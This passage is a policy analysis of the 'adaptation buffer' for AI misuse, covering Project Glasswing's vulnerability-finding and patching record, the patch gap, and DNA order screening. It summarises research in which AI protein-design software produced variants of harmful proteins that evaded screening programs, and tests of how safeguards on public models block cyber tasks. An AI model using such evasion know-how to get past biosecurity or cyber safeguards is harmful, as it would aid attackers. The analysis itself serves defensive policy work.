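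Toner's reason is that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. A government trying to contain one, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage, would have to watch more people every year. She imagines a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

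Many supporters of open-weight models end their argument at the claim that restrictions are hopeless, but Toner points out that the danger remains even if that is true. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when we know a capability is coming and when it is widely available. In that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve the detection of new diseases, plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and help power and water companies rework their security. Many of these measures don't involve AI. Toner offers them only as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

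Developers can extend the buffer by holding back open releases for months or years, which Toner supports. Researchers can also start it sooner by forecasting dangerous skills earlier. Six months of extra warning gives defenders as much time as six months of extra delay and doesn't take a useful model away from anyone, but it helps only if people act on it.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no large benefit to novices, which suggests that she may have dated the start too early. For defences that take years to build, dating it too early is better than dating it too late.

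She admits that the buffer may be too short. Critical services might be very hard to secure, several new threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. Something like this third case happened in August 2026, when Z.ai more than doubled its model's scores on exploitation tests without training a new base model.

Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is partly about how long restrictions would last. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation would, if pressed, settle for a delay of a year or two while defenders prepare, which is close to her own view. She mainly disagrees with people who expect the restrictions to last.

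### Avoidance, defence and remedy

A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a more systematic way to look for defences. It divides the path to harm into stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Limits on access act on the development or spread of the capability, while adaptation assumes that both will happen and reduces the damage that follows.

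Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into avoidance, which makes harmful use rarer, defence, which makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy, which limits the damage once it has succeeded. Suppose that a gang uses an open-weight model to break into hospitals and lock their records for ransom:

- **Avoidance.** Governments can agree to pursue such gangs across borders, so that criminals expect to be caught. Hospitals can make staff names and contact details harder to find, which gives the gang less material for fraudulent emails.
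- **Defence.** Hospitals can fix flaws in their software, train staff to recognise fraudulent emails and share warnings with one another.
- **Remedy.** Hospitals can keep copies of their records offline, install backup power and practise restoring their systems. A compensation scheme can spread the losses.

Imperfect measures can greatly reduce harm when combined, even if attackers can still get the same model. If avoidance deters 30 of 100 attacks, defence stops 80% of the remaining 70, and remedy halves the damage from the 14 that succeed, total harm falls by 93%.

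Remedies help much less when the harm is a death. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but compensation cannot bring back a patient who died while the computers were down. For a pandemic, most of the defensive work has to happen before an attack or in its first weeks.

Bernardi and colleagues point to road deaths and smoking as dangers that societies have learned to reduce. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. These examples are encouraging about whether people can adapt but much less so about how fast, because measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood.

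### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main trial of the adaptation buffer so far. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders in April 2026 because it expected other developers to build similar models soon. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. These were sensible choices in one respect, because a single fix by Apple or Microsoft can protect many customers.

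The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI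 models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, but nobody outside the company can check that estimate.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Punto Informatico reports a total of just over 9,300 patches, or software fixes, by early October, about seven for every 100 flaws found. The true share of flaws fixed could be higher, because one patch can repair several flaws and some partners may not have reported their patches. Even so, these figures strongly suggest a large backlog.

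### What had a fix when GLM-5.3 appeared

Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the project in any detail. Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in free software that other people maintain, often as volunteers. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard. The September figures in the table come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck written less than two weeks after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

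| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 1.6% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 1.7% |

When an open-weight model with similar skill at building exploits became available, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in 50 of the possible flaws on Anthropic's list. The problem is somewhat less serious than that suggests, because nobody has checked most of the findings on the list. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real.

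Checking flaws is slow, and it delayed the reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May. By November the total was 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them. At that autumn's rate of about 25 fixes a week, clearing the remaining reports would take more than three years, even if Anthropic sent no more.

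Some of the delay was normal. Anthropic pointed out in May that many reports were recent and that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies that could repair their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a weaker public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The shortage was of people with the time and authority to change the software, and a better model for finding flaws doesn't solve that problem.

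Garrity judges the record more harshly in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger and calls the result a "staggering failure". He also doubts the quality of the findings. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

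The evidence on severity is a good reason to discount Anthropic's largest numbers. The count of 217 is less convincing, because the company's own dashboard lists 629 and Garrity found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without recording them in the ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in June about the lack of detail. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that something about the data looked "fishy". Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by publishing how many fixes each partner has released.

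Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

Another of his findings supports Anthropic's case for hurrying. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. When several people find the same flaw independently, a criminal may find it too. Anthropic has noticed the same trend. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

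A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies and lets users learn about a danger sooner, but attackers also learn about it sooner. Anthropic was still holding serious reports that were more than 90 days old, so some maintainers will probably miss a 30-day deadline as well.

### Who was left out

The first partners were mostly technology companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented before. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The project then had some 200 participants, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands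 of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

In October the company merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams at businesses, charities, universities and public bodies can apply for the lowest level, which covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malware. Organisations that test defences by simulating attacks can apply for the middle level. The highest level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, whose members Anthropic and the US government vet jointly.

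This programme reached far more defenders than the original one, but it opened six months after Mythos was announced and more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released. Many smaller organisations had no access to a restricted model during the period that was supposed to be their head start.

Access to the model alone would not have protected every organisation. A small water utility, for example, runs software that other companies wrote, and it usually can't repair a flaw even if a model finds it. It depends on its suppliers to produce a fix and on its own staff to install it. Giving the model to suppliers was therefore a reasonable priority, as long as somebody also helped their customers install the fixes.

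The safeguards on public models also restrict defenders who lack special access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because the same request can come from an attacker or a security team. In tests on ten simulated attack tasks with five attempts each, the public safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt every time. The model completed four of the 50 attempts with the lowest level of approved access and 34 with the middle level.

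Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated a break-in. An investigator has to examine malicious code and retrace an intruder's steps, which looks a lot like planning an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run without any company's approval and without sending evidence of the break-in to an outside developer.

This is the best example of how open models can help defenders. A verification programme could reduce the need for open models, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest level within a few days. But some attackers in 2026 gained privileged access in under three hours, so an organisation would need to be approved before an attack. The attackers in the Cairn campaign used the same model, so a ban on publishing it would have hindered both attackers and defenders.

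### The patch gap

Publishing a fix for a software flaw leaves users in some ways worse off until they install it, a period called the patch gap. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out how to exploit the flaw on every machine that still runs the old version. AI speeds up this comparison but not a hospital's process for approving updates.

Anthropic's count of fixed flaws doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes, and the company notes that a published fix may not be widely installed. Epoch AI's June prediction of more attacks depended on how fast companies fixed flaws. It should therefore also depend on how fast their customers install the fixes.

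Suppose that 10,000 organisations use a program, and that each week a tenth of those still exposed install the fix. At these illustrative rates, about 6,600 are still exposed after four weeks and about 650 after six months. The last organisations to install the fix matter so much because an attacker who needs only one victim can still choose among them. They often have the fewest staff.

If organisations install fixes at the same rate, publishing technical details sooner leaves more of them exposed when attackers get those details. Anthropic used to publish full details 45 days after a fix, when about half the organisations in the example would still be exposed. It will now publish them after 30 days, when nearly two-thirds would still be exposed. The change makes sense only if attackers would work out most flaws by themselves in that time, as Anthropic believes they would.

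Automatic updates can close most of the gap for browsers and phones. They are riskier for a machine that controls a water pump or monitors a patient, since a faulty update could do as much damage as an attack. Organisations that run such machines need protection that doesn't depend on any particular fix. Anthropic recommends familiar steps such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping detailed logs. These steps would also have helped against the Cairn attackers' simple methods.

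### Months of warning and years of work

In 2026, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Only some defences can be ready in that time.

| Defence | Time it takes | Possible within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing one serious open-source flaw | About two weeks on average | Yes |
| Fixing hundreds of flaws in one browser | Weeks, for a well-staffed developer | Yes |
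| Requiring a second proof of identity at login | Weeks or months | Usually |
| Clearing Anthropic's open-source reports | Over three years at the rate of autumn 2026 | No |
| Replacing old hospital or utility systems | Years | No |
| Developing a vaccine for a new disease | About 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines | No |

Hospitals keep expensive equipment for a decade or more, and some of it runs software that its maker no longer updates. Whatever flaws an AI model finds in that software, a hospital can't replace every scanner in six months, but in that time it can disconnect the oldest machines from the internet or put them on a separate network. This doesn't fix the flaws, but it makes them harder for attackers to reach.

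The vaccine figure is the fastest on record, and it counts only the time to the first authorisations. Making enough doses for the world took much longer. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine have to exist before the outbreak, so a government that waits to build them until an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities appears will start too late.

But the buffer can begin before a particular model is released. Brundage and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that AI would help people find flaws in software. Bernardi and colleagues describe how two American research agencies acted on a forecast of this kind, paying for work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. A government that expects such tools can start replacing old hospital systems without knowing who will build the tools or when. It can wait to repair individual flaws until a model has found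 them.

The slow defences therefore have to rest on the least certain forecasts. This is a less serious drawback because most of them, unlike restrictions on access, have uses beyond countering AI misuse. Vaccine factories and stocks of masks help in a natural pandemic, and newer computers make a hospital safer from ordinary criminals. If the feared model never arrives, much of the money will still have been well spent.

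### Screening orders for DNA

One of the quicker defences in biology is to screen orders for DNA. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make any sequence a customer specifies. Some of these companies compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies an attacker a material he needs even if a model has told him how to use it.

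In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* how AI could get harmful proteins past screening programs. They used open-source protein-design software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. The programs missed many of these versions because their sequences differed enough from the originals, although some would probably have worked in the same way. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so they couldn't be sure which versions would be dangerous.

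The team began the work in 2023 and kept it quiet while helping the makers of screening software improve their programs. The improved programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team published only after these improvements, and it left the most sensitive data with an independent organisation that decides who may see it.

This is the adaptation buffer on a small scale, and it went better than the open-source part of Glasswing. Only a few companies had to change their software, and they could do it without waiting for millions of users. But anyone with the same free software could have found the gap, so the researchers' head start depended on nobody else finding and using it first.

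The remaining 3% matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If he orders 20 different versions and each has a 3% chance of getting through, there is about a 46% chance that at least one does. He would almost certainly set off an alarm as well, since the chance that all 20 get through is negligible. Whether the screening stops him then depends on how the company responds. He can try another company if this one only cancels the order, but telling the police and other suppliers about his failed attempts would alert them to him.

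Screening also fails if a customer can find a company that doesn't do it. The American screening rules that Toner mentions came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They applied only to buyers with federal research funding, so they never bound a malicious actor with private money. Making every supplier screen its orders would require a law and international agreement, but the software already exists, so screening could be in place much sooner than a new vaccine factory.
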